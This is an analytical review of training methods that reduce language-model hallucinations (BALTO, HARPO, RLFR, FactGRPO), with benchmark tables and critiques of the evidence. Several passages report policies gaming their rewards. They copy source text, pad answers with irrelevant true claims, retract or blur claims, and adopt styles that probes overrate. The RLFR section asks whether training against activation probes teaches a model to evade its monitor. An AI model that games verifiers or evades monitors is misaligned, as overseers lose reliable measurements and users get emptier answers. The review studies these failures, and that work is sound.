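Scaling weakens the argument further, because GRPO divides its update by all 100 tokens and BALTO by only 22. In units of σ², GRPO's lower bound becomes 100/100² = 0.010 and BALTO's upper bound 16/22² = 0.033, so the bounds no longer show which method varies less. If the token gradients were uncorrelated, BALTO's variance would be 0.0045, which is still smaller than GRPO's, but by a factor of about two instead of 45. The proof also leaves out the variation between answers with different labels. *BALTO* calls the result formal motivation rather than a tight guarantee for the optimizer used.

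A second theorem shows that GRPO's expected update shrinks towards zero as p, the share of answers without errors, approaches 0. As p approaches 1, GRPO's penalty on a rare bad answer, −√(p/(1 − p)), grows without limit. The first problem is real, as the all-wrong groups show. The second is much milder in practice, because the penalty is about −2.6 in a group of eight answers with one failure.

During training on RAGTruth, a collection of tasks with source documents, BALTO's gradients had an average size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for whole-answer rewards. Smaller gradients are expected when most tokens contribute nothing, so they don't show that the direction of the update is more reliable. The training curves are better evidence, because faithfulness rose faster and ended higher under BALTO on all three benchmarks.

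### Results on three benchmarks

The third benchmark, ConFiQA, contains questions whose supplied passages conflict with each other and with real-world facts. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on each benchmark's training questions and scored them on its test questions using three metrics.

- Faithfulness is the share of answers in which the verifier finds no unsupported claim. This is stricter than precision, since one bad claim fails the answer.
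- Informativeness is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question.
- Q-Score is the product of the two.

BALTO was compared with FSPO and two versions of GRPO. The binary version of GRPO gives an answer 1 if it is clean and 0 if not, and the share version uses the proportion of supported claims. Unlike Li and Ng's original, the FSPO baseline uses the proportion of supported claims as its starting reward and gives nothing for a correct final answer. Each cell gives faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score, in per cent.

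| Policy | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 34.6 / 100 / 34.6 | 40.4 / 100 / 40.4 | 68.2 / 100 / 68.2 |
| GRPO, binary | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 |
| GRPO, share | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 |
| FSPO | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 |
| BALTO | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
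| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 57.1 / 100 / 57.1 | 62.2 / 100 / 62.2 | 80.3 / 100 / 80.3 |
| GRPO, binary | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 |
| GRPO, share | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 |
| FSPO | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 |
| BALTO | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness in all six settings and the highest Q-Score of any trained policy. Its average lead over the best competitor is 3.1 points on faithfulness and 2.7 on Q-Score. It also led on both measures when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval.

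Some of these leads are small. Every faithfulness and informativeness figure for FinLLM-Eval in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 133, so the test set probably has 133 questions. For the 8B model, BALTO would then lead share-based GRPO on faithfulness (92.5% against 91.7%) by a single answer, and the published figures include no repeated runs. Whole-answer rewards achieved nearly all of the rise in faithfulness from 34.6%. BALTO's advantage in this setting is in informativeness, where it leads by nine answers.

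On the same questions, by contrast, FSPO's answers were usually at least as long as the untrained model's, but four in ten contained an unsupported claim.

### What each part contributes

The researchers then changed parts of the method for Qwen3-8B. The table gives the results on FinLLM-Eval. The second column shows what each faithful token would get in the example with 2 wrong and 20 faithful tokens.

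| Variant | Credit in the example | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0 | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Half the balanced credit | +0.05 | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| BALTO | +0.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Twice the balanced credit | +0.2 | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Fixed credit of 0.3 | +0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed credit of 1 | +1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Penalty on the whole claim | varies | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

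With penalties alone, the policy showed the expected avoidance by writing less. It was also less faithful on all three benchmarks than with the credit. So even if the only goal is fewer errors, a policy does better when training also reinforces its correct statements.

The two fixed credits imitate the reward design that Wen and colleagues used in RLFH, but they have the opposite effect. The policy wrote more claims, and more than half of its answers still contained an error, probably because a fixed credit doesn't shrink as errors become rare. In an answer with 1 wrong token and 20 faithful ones, a credit of 0.3 per faithful token adds up to +6 against a penalty of −1, so the reward mostly encourages the policy to state facts. BALTO's credit would fall to +0.05 per faithful token.

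These runs are good evidence for scaling the credit with the number of errors, but weaker evidence for an exact balance, because doubling the credit lowered faithfulness by only 2.3 points. On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, a fixed credit of 1 also gave higher faithfulness than a fixed credit of 0.3. This doesn't follow from the argument about balance, and it may be noise between runs.

Penalising the whole claim instead of only the wrong tokens lowered faithfulness by 10 points and informativeness by 11. In the revenue example, this variant discourages mentioning the revenue and the year as well as the wrong percentage. This comparison is the most direct evidence that locating the error within a claim helps, although the researchers tested it only on financial questions, where an error is often a single number.

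### Mistakes in the labels

Any system of this kind depends on its labels. To check them, human annotators independently reviewed 90 samples, 30 from each benchmark.

| Stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims as hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the wrong tokens in correctly identified claims | 94.6% | 89.8% |

The weakest figure, 81.3%, means that nearly a fifth of the claims the verifier rejected were supported. If mistakes at the three stages are independent, roughly a quarter of the penalised tokens are correct, and roughly a quarter of the wrong tokens are not penalised.

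The researchers also added errors to the labels on purpose, again with Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval. Removing the penalty from a random 20% of the wrong tokens lowered the Q-Score from 53.6 to 48.7. Marking a random 20% of the faithful tokens as wrong lowered it to 33.2, with faithfulness at 76.5% and informativeness at 43.4%.

The second test is more severe than the first because faithful tokens are far more common than hallucinated ones. In the example, the first test removes fewer than one of the two penalties on average. The second adds four penalties on correct tokens, so two thirds of all penalties fall on correct text. It also adds penalties to answers that had no errors and would otherwise have had no effect on training. Where errors are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can outnumber the correct detections, so a detector that misses some errors may be a better source of penalties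 than one that flags too much.

Random mistakes are also less harmful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning. Errors that a policy can find and reproduce may stall or ruin training, even if they are less frequent. Flipping labels at random can't simulate these reproducible errors.

BALTO instructs its verifier to accept a claim only if the claim "aligns perfectly" with the documents, and to compare the answer with the original wording. A verifier that follows these instructions strictly would reject some accurate paraphrases. The policy could then avoid penalties by staying close to the documents' wording, much as the T5 policy in Fine-Grained RLHF did when its factuality model misjudged rephrased sentences.

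### Whether the answers kept their content

*BALTO* concludes that the method reduces hallucinations without simply making answers shorter or more cautious. On FinLLM-Eval, however, informativeness is 57.9% for the 8B model and 42.1% for the 4B model, so more than half of the 4B model's answers contained fewer claims than the untrained model's answers to the same questions.

Training also lowered the 4B model's Q-Score, the researchers' own summary measure, on two of the three benchmarks, from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. Taken at face value, these scores mean that training made the model worse on both.

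That comparison is unfair to BALTO, though, because the measure compares the untrained model's answers with themselves, which makes its informativeness 100% by definition. If the untrained model answered every question again with some randomness, the new answer would have at least as many claims as the old one only a little more than half the time, depending on how often the two tied. At an informativeness of 50% to 60%, the untrained 4B model's Q-Score on FinLLM-Eval would be about 29 to 34, which is below BALTO's 37.3. The 8B model's 57.9% is likewise close to what an unchanged model might score. Ties are more common in short answers, which may be why every trained policy in the results table scores above 90% on ConFiQA.

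If training had only deleted false claims, every answer that used to contain an error would have fewer claims than before, and every other answer would be unchanged. Informativeness would then equal the untrained model's faithfulness.

| Model and benchmark | Informativeness if training only deleted false claims | BALTO's informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, RAGTruth | 40.4% | 71.1% |
| 8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6% | 57.9% |
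| 4B, RAGTruth | 62.2% | 56.7% |
| 4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1% | 42.1% |

For the 8B model, informativeness is far above the deletion figure. On at least 23% of the FinLLM-Eval questions, the untrained answer contained an error and the trained answer had at least as many claims. Since 92.5% of all trained answers contained no errors, most of the trained answers to these questions must contain supported claims in place of the errors. This suggests that the trained model corrected wrong claims, or at least replaced them.

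The 4B model falls below the deletion figure. On at least 15% of the FinLLM-Eval questions, the untrained model had already written a clean answer and the trained model wrote a shorter one. Some of this is variation between samples, but the overall drop in claims suggests that the 4B model improved partly by avoiding them.

The measure can't show how much content was lost, because an answer with one fewer claim scores the same as one with ten fewer. It also doesn't account for whether claims are relevant or specific, so answers that replaced exact figures with vague ones would score as equally informative and more faithful.

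### Checks that did not use the training verifier

The same verifier produced the training signal, the faithfulness scores and the claim counts, so a model that had learned its quirks would score well on all of them. This may have happened on RAGTruth, where the verifier rated the trained 8B model more faithful (98.4%) than Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model from Anthropic (96.3%). The 8B model may really be more faithful after training on that task, but unlike Claude, it was also trained to satisfy the verifier.

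The researchers ran three checks that didn't depend on this verifier. On ConFiQA, they used a simple matching rule to compare how often a model gave the answer in the altered passages with how often it gave the real-world answer. A score above 50 means that the altered answer was more common. BALTO raised the 8B model's score from 70.6 to 80.2, while the best competitor reached 74.4. The 4B model's score rose only from 36.8 to 38.6, even though its faithfulness rose from 80.3% to 99.0%, so it still gave the real-world answer more often after training. The conflicting passages supported both answers, which is probably why the verifier accepted either one.

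On MT-RAG, a set of conversations about supplied documents, BALTO raised the share of the reference answers' words that appeared in the model's answers from 44.7% to 47.4%, while share-based GRPO left it about the same (44.4%). BALTO's answers also contained fewer words that weren't in the reference answers. These results are some independent evidence that the answers didn't become emptier, though copying also raises word overlap.

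For the last check, DeepSeek-V3.2 compared pairs of answers in both orders and picked the one people would prefer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each competitor won against BALTO.

| Competitor | RAGTruth, 8B | RAGTruth, 4B | FinLLM-Eval, 8B | FinLLM-Eval, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary | 45.1 | 39.8 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| GRPO, share | 37.2 | 35.2 | 37.2 | 57.7 |
| FSPO | 34.2 | 22.7 | 46.6 | 42.5 |

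BALTO won 11 of the 12 comparisons. It lost to share-based GRPO with the 4B model on FinLLM-Eval, where GRPO had a win rate of 57.7%, although BALTO's answers were clean more often (88.7% against 78.2%). With about 133 questions, chance could produce a split that wide, and it could also explain BALTO's narrower wins on this benchmark. The judge could also declare ties, and the published formula doesn't specify how they count. If they count as losses for the competitor, the table exaggerates BALTO's lead.

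The number of claims in an answer was a poor guide to whether this judge preferred it. With the 8B model, binary GRPO did better against BALTO than share-based GRPO did on both benchmarks, although its answers were much less informative by the verifier's count.

These results don't compare the trained policies with the untrained model, which would be the most useful comparison for a reader. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for other faithfulness rewards in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, and their results give reason for caution. They trained four models, of up to 9 billion parameters, to answer from retrieved passages. A whole-answer reward for supported sentences, the same reward with a copying penalty, and a sentence-level reward all raised the faithfulness score. But neither of the two language models used as judges preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's.

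Copying explains much of the higher scores. On one benchmark, sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were 3.7 times as likely to be unsupported as sentences it copied from the passages. After plain GRPO training on that reward, the copied share of its text rose from 39% to 73%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward reached 98.9%, while the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The sentence-level reward did much less damage, but it also increased copying in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

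Pham and colleagues did not test BALTO, and parts of its design should limit this problem. An answer copied in full has no errors and so earns no credit. But in a partly copied answer, copied tokens get the same credit as tokens the model phrased itself, and the penalties fall mostly on the model's own phrasing. A count of copied words before and after training would show whether BALTO's policies became better at using the documents or merely quoted them more.

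Such a check is practical, because the same researchers built a reward around it. The reward credits only sentences that are not copied, say more than the question does and are supported by the passages. At the median, the error rate of the model's own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences in its own words rose by 46%. The two judges rated these answers about as highly as the untrained model's. The method also made models refuse less often, including on questions that the passages couldn't answer.

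### Adding a reward for writing quality: HARPO

BALTO has no reward for a well-written answer. Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei included one in *HARPO*, a method they published in October 2026. They trained a single reward model both to mark hallucinated spans in answers based on documents and to choose the better of two pieces of creative writing. If the reward model marks nothing, the answer earns 1 plus a score for writing quality. Otherwise the reward is minus the marked share of the text, with no writing score. GRPO gives every token this one number, so the marked spans affect only the size of the penalty, not which tokens receive it.

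With Qwen3-4B, training on the hallucination reward alone cut the share of summaries marked as hallucinated from 7.3% to 0.7%. But the creative writing score fell from 17.0 to 9.7, the general prompt score fell from 11.2 to 5.3, and the answers became shorter. HARPO cut the hallucination rate to 1.1% and raised the two scores to 27.5 and 12.4. Simply averaging the two rewards gave a hallucination rate of 3.7%, a slightly higher writing score (28.8) and a general score of only 5.6.

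Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these hallucination rates come from the reward model used in training. On summaries labelled by people, the reward model detected only 61% of those with hallucinations, so the true rates are probably higher, and some of the improvement may come from the trained model making errors that it misses. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once.

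## Reading the reward from the model's own activations: RLFR

RLFH and BALTO use a language model to find false statements in every sampled answer. A probe can do this with far less computation because it only reads activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token. In February 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, published RLFR (Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards), which takes its reward from probes. The policy answers from memory and a grader checks the answers against the web, so the results concern factual accuracy.

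### Probes for names, dates and citations

RLFR builds on *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, September 2025), which trained probes to mark hallucinated tokens while a model is still writing. The probes target hallucinated entities, mainly people, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity is a fixed run of tokens in the answer, so there is no need to match a paraphrased claim to the original words.

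Obeso and colleagues collected more than 20,000 prompts, called LongFact++, and asked several models for as many specific details as possible. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

The simplest of their probes is a linear classifier. If hᵢ is the activation vector of token i at a layer near the end of the model, the probe gives the token the score

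pᵢ = σ( w · hᵢ + b )

Training sets w and b to minimise

(1 − ω) · Σᵢ cᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i of entity s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty that grows as a score moves away from its label y, which is 1 for hallucinated text and 0 otherwise. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens lie outside entities.

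If only the token "02" is wrong in "born in 2002", the token-wise sum still pushes the scores of "born" and "in" towards 1. The span-max sum requires only one high score in a hallucinated entity, but low scores throughout a supported one. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from the steadier token-wise signal and then learns to concentrate on the wrong token.

Obeso and colleagues evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5. On long answers by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached 0.87, and a version that also trains small adapters inside the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. The probes also worked on text by other models, where their AUC was usually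 within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUC on their own model's text.

The better probe still makes many mistakes with an AUC of 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, it finds 72% of the hallucinated ones. If a quarter of an answer's entities are hallucinated, nearly 30% of the flags are false alarms. BALTO's experiments with deliberate label errors suggest that false alarms harm training more than missed hallucinations do.

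The labels have errors too. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 factual errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. Their labelling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and rejected 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

Using such a probe as a direct penalty would also encourage vague answers. If the model replaces an invented citation with "several studies", it removes the entity and leaves the probe little to flag. The probe is also weak at detecting errors about how real entities relate to each other, because each name may be correct.

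Obeso and colleagues did not use their probes as rewards, but in one experiment they stopped a model and made it abstain whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. But it attempted only 19.1% of the questions, down from 76.1%, so it gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before.

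Obeso and colleagues also noticed that training adapters only to detect hallucinations could make the model more cautious. When asked how to treat a woman with mania three days after giving birth, the original Llama-3.3-70B gave a lithium dose that they consider too low and overstated the drug's safety during breastfeeding. In the published excerpts, the adapted model gave no doses and advised caution. The researchers call its answer safer but less detailed. This evidence is anecdotal. Limiting more strictly how far the adapters could change the model's output preserved the quality of its answers and made detection only slightly worse.

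### Rewarding the repair of a flagged claim

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied RLFR to Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT, using the LongFact++ prompts. Two of the method's four probes find doubtful claims, and the other two grade the policy's attempts to repair them.

1. The policy answers a prompt. A localisation probe marks where each checkable entity begins and ends. The term "entity" is broader here and covers any specific assertion that someone could verify.
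2. A classification probe estimates how likely each entity is to be hallucinated, and flags it if the probability is at least 0.7.
3. A separate prompt tells the policy that a grader has flagged this claim in a student's text. The policy chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates how likely the repair is to have succeeded.
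5. Reinforcement learning compares 32 repairs of the same claim and raises the probability of the better ones.

In one published answer, the policy called Babe Ruth a "12-time World Series champion". In its repair, which begins "actually, let me check that", it changed the number to seven. In another answer, it named the parents of the YouTuber PewDiePie, then withdrew the names and advised the reader to check them.

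RLFR trains the policy to correct a claim after a monitor flags it. The reward depends only on the correction, and all the tokens in a correction share one score. Unlike BALTO, RLFR does not lower the probability of "12-time" where the policy wrote it, so any improvement in the accuracy of the policy's ordinary answers would be a side effect.

To train the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check about five million entities from Gemma's answers. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and left 12% undecided. Gemini also graded about 660,000 attempts by Gemma, before RLFR training, to repair unsupported claims. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right detail.

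A frozen copy of the untrained Gemma runs the reward probes and also judges each repair as text. In outline, the reward is the product of three factors: whether the repair is legible, whether it is substantive (specific and on topic), and the probe's score. An illegible repair gets −0.2, and an insubstantial one gets 0, as does a decision to maintain the claim. Otherwise, if q is the probe's score,

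reward for a correction = q, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95

reward for a retraction = 0.65 · (q − λ, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95)

A correction that is less specific than the original claim can earn at most 0.65. After each round of training, λ changes by 0.2 times the difference between the share of retractions and 40%. Retractions therefore lose value whenever their share exceeds 40%, which pushes the policy towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

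Without this constraint, retraction would be the obvious strategy. With the untrained model's success rates and λ = 0, a retraction earns about 0.65 × 0.69 = 0.45 on average and a correction about 0.15. Prasad and colleagues' results at different stages of training show the policy going through a phase of favoring retraction. The table gives averages over three runs with one repair per flag. The last column counts hallucinated entities in the policy's answers without any repairs.

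| Training steps | Caught errors corrected | Caught errors retracted | Hallucinated entities per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 17.5 |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 17.5 |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 17.3 |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 16.4 |
| 300 | 13% | 43% | 15.6 |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 15.8 |

After 60 steps the policy retracted half of the errors that the monitor caught and corrected almost none. Its ordinary answers had not improved by then, so learning to retract claims did not by itself make them more accurate. Corrections became common later, presumably once λ had grown, and errors in the ordinary answers fell only as the policy learned to correct.

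Because maintaining a claim earned zero reward, the policy also learned to change almost every flagged claim, even though about one flag in seven falls on a true claim. The untrained Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of these true claims, depending on the run, while the trained policy maintained practically none.

### How the 58% divides

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces hallucinations by 58% on 999 new prompts, with Gemini again counting the hallucinated entities. In the full system, the monitor reads the answer as the policy writes it. When the monitor flags a claim, the policy writes 32 repairs, the probes choose one, and the policy continues its answer with that repair in the text. The table compares this system with simpler ones, using averages calculated from the published results. "Net repaired" is the number of errors that repairs fixed, minus the true claims they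 spoiled.

| Setup | Hallucinated entities per answer | Net repaired | Left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 17.5 | – | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | – | 15.8 | 10% |
| Untrained model, repairs in the text | 13.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, repairs kept separate | 15.8 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, repairs in the text | 9.7 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 57% |
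| Trained model, best of 32 repairs in the text | 9.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 58% |

Of the 58%, 10 points come from the trained model alone, which is all a user would gain from running it without the monitor. Another 35 come from placing repairs in the context, because the model then makes fewer false claims in the rest of its answer. The repairs themselves contribute about 13 points.

The untrained model reached 31% with the same monitor and with repairs in the text, so more than half of the total required no reinforcement learning. Training added 27 points. About 10 of these came from better ordinary answers, 10 from a stronger effect of repairs on later text, and 7 from better repairs.

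It is less clear why a repair improves the text after it. Goodfire's post announcing the method, *Features as Rewards*, suggests that correcting an early error prevents later errors that would have built on it, and that repairs push the model towards factual accuracy in general. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with false opening sentences favours the second explanation, since an early error in a biography had almost no influence on later claims. A text full of corrections may prompt the model to continue as a careful writer would.

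For each answer, the full system corrects about 1.2 false claims, but it retracts another 1.9 and spoils 0.9 true ones. A retraction counts as a removed hallucination, although the reader still has no answer. Some corrections also replace a specific false claim with a vague true one. Among the randomly chosen repairs that Prasad and colleagues published, one replaces an invented car accident with the general causes of severe blood loss. Another replaces a made-up reference, "Weinberg et al. (2010)", with a mention of "numerous studies". Gemini graded both as fixed.

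### What the probes add, and what they cost

Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 repairs for each flagged claim from Gemma before RLFR training and used the probes to choose among them. The share of caught errors that Gemma corrected rose from 4% to 14%, and the share it retracted rose from 13% to 20%. When Gemma instead graded its own repairs in words, on a scale of 1 to 10, the shares were only 6% and 16%. Gemma can therefore sometimes write the right correction, and probes on its activations identify it better than its own verbal grades do.

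Other ways of using Gemma's judgement worked less well. In an earlier version of the project, training against Gemma's verbal grades made the policy hallucinate more. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on the data they had used for the correction probe, but this raised the rate of successful corrections by only 2 to 4 points.

They did not train a policy with Gemini as the verifier, because of the cost. They estimate that web searches alone would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps. Computing the probe rewards for those steps cost $3,818, about 90 times less, but this excludes the price of the labels. At the same rate of $35 per thousand searches, checking five million entities twice in batches of ten would cost about $35,000, and grading 660,000 repairs about $23,000. Including the labels, the probes are roughly six times cheaper for a single training run, and the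 saving grows each time someone reuses them.

### Tests for avoidance

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the trained policy had only become more cautious. Without repairs, its answers contained 63.4 checkable entities on average, compared with 63.6 for the untrained model. The number of hallucinated entities fell by 1.7, so other entities must have replaced most of them. The count is also a fair test for vagueness, since an answer with fewer names and dates would contain fewer entities.

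It does not show that the replacements were true. Gemini leaves some entities undecided, and these do not count as hallucinated, so a policy that shifted from refutable claims to obscure ones would get the same result. The published figures don't separate supported entities from undecided ones.

When the text included repairs, the average fell to 59.1 entities. Prasad and colleagues think the model became more careful once its errors were corrected in the text. These answers had 4.5 fewer entities than the untrained model's, and 8 fewer hallucinated ones. Leaving out entities could therefore explain a little over half of the drop in hallucinations, or more if the total count includes entities that appear only in the repairs.

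In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, about what chance would produce. Gemini was instructed to judge completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, so the result is evidence that training did not make ordinary answers less informative. A 10% drop in errors also made no visible difference to Gemini's overall preference.

The comparison used only answers without repairs. An answer from the full system contains about six interruptions, and Prasad and colleagues did not test whether readers prefer it to the original. In about 3% of these answers, a bad repair derailed the rest. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy at one point wrote that it did not know the case, then kept describing it and retracting what it had written.

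On ten standard benchmarks, scores mostly stayed within one point of the untrained model's. The exception was MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is probably real, though small. The result on the mathematics benchmark MATH is weak evidence either way, because Prasad and colleagues' test program probably failed to recognise many correct answers. They measured 23.3 for the untrained Gemma, while Google reports 83.8.

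### One grader, and a monitor that misses errors

Gemini labelled the data for all four probes, counted the hallucinations in the evaluation, graded the repairs and judged the blind comparison. If it wrongly accepts some kind of statement, the probes learn to accept it too, and a policy that makes more such statements scores better on every measure. Prasad and colleagues manually checked over 500 of Gemini's labels and grades but published no error rate. Obeso and colleagues tested a comparable labelling procedure and found that it wrongly rejected roughly one true entity in six. Errors at that rate would affect several entities in each answer, whereas the model's own improvement amounts to 1.7 per answer. The improvement appeared in all three training runs, so it is unlikely to be random noise, but a shared bias would also appear in all three.

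The monitor is the other weak point. In answers with repairs in the text, 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinated entities. The policy correctly resolved 58% of the errors it was asked about, mostly by retracting them. So about two thirds of the hallucinated entities in these answers were not successfully repaired.

### Should a probe supply the reward?

A common objection to training against probes is that the policy will learn to evade them. A probe detects a pattern in the activations that tends to accompany some property of the text, such as falsehood. If the reward depends on the policy's own activations, training might change the pattern without reducing the false claims. The developer would then have a useless reward and no monitor. Losing the monitor matters more if the probe was meant to detect something like deception.

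Prasad and colleagues address this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma. The policy writes a repair, the frozen copy processes it as text, and the probes read the copy's activations. The reward isn't computed from the policy's own activations, so training doesn't directly reward disguising them. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations.

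The results support this for Prasad and colleagues' training. After 360 steps, the reward probes chose repairs about equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained policy. The chosen repairs corrected 22.7% of caught errors and retracted 32.7% with the frozen copy, compared with 22.9% and 32.4% with the trained policy. The monitor caught 62% of hallucinated entities in the untrained model's ordinary answers and 61% in the trained model's.

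But the frozen copy blocks only one way of gaming the reward. The policy can still find wording that the probes overrate, as it could with any learned reward model that reads text. Gemini's grades are evidence against this, because the share of successful repairs also rose when Gemini graded them using web search. The probes were trained on Gemini's labels, though, so wording that Gemini overrates would pass both checks.

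In a Stanford course report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using a probe on the model's own activations as the reward. The probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), but training on it lowered accuracy by 25 points from one starting model and by 22 from another, because the policy adopted stylistic habits that had accompanied correct solutions. Multiplying the probe's score by the verdict of an exact answer checker prevented the collapse.

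The project is weak evidence about RLFR because it used a tiny model on an arithmetic task. Still, stylistic habits are visible in the text, so a frozen copy might have rewarded them too. The remedy is also hard to apply to biographies and legal summaries, which have no exact checker.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might learn to evade the probes with further training, but leave the question open. They published no run in which the reward came from the policy's own activations, so we don't know how much the frozen copy contributed over 360 steps.

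## Whole-answer rewards, padding and refusal: FactGRPO and Binary RAR

A dense reward takes extra work because the trainer has to find the tokens behind each verdict, and this is worthwhile only if it teaches a policy something that one score for the whole answer does not. FactGRPO and Binary RAR, both from 2025, use whole-answer scores. In their published experiments, policies learned to pad their answers under one kind of score, and to shorten them or refuse under another. In both methods the policy answers from memory and a verifier checks the answers against web pages, so the results concern factual accuracy.

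### FactGRPO and the incentive to pad

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* introduces FactGRPO. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, developed the method because reasoning models make more errors in long answers than similar models without reasoning training. On six sets of long-answer questions, DeepSeek-R1's precision was 10 points below DeepSeek-V3's on average, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points below Qwen2.5-32B's.

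They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before it answers. The verifier ignores the reasoning and checks only the final answer. It is a faster version of VeriScore, a checker that extracts the verifiable claims, runs a Google search for each and has a language model compare the claim with the results. Running these steps in parallel cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, with 32 GPUs serving the verifier. If the evidence supports S of an answer's T claims, the reward is

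S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance through W, which is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. A version of GRPO then compares four answers to the same question.

The "+ 1" prevents division by zero and lowers the reward for very short answers. An answer with one true claim gets 0.50 from the first term and an answer with fifty gets 0.98, although both have a precision of 100%. A refusal contains no claims and gets 0.

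The first term does encourage padding, however. Suppose the evidence supports 10 of an answer's 20 claims. The term is 10/21 = 0.48. If the policy adds ten true claims that have nothing to do with the question, it becomes 20/31 = 0.65, although every original error is still there. In general, adding a claim that has a probability p of being supported raises the expected value if

(S + p) / (T + 2) > S / (T + 1), which simplifies to p > S / (T + 1)

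So a claim is worth adding whenever its probability of being supported exceeds the current value of the term. General-knowledge claims nearly always meet this condition. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked the policy who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

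### What each term of the reward does

The ablations show each term's effect, averaged over the six test sets. The original VeriScore counted the claims, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the untrained model's.

| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
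| Factuality only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
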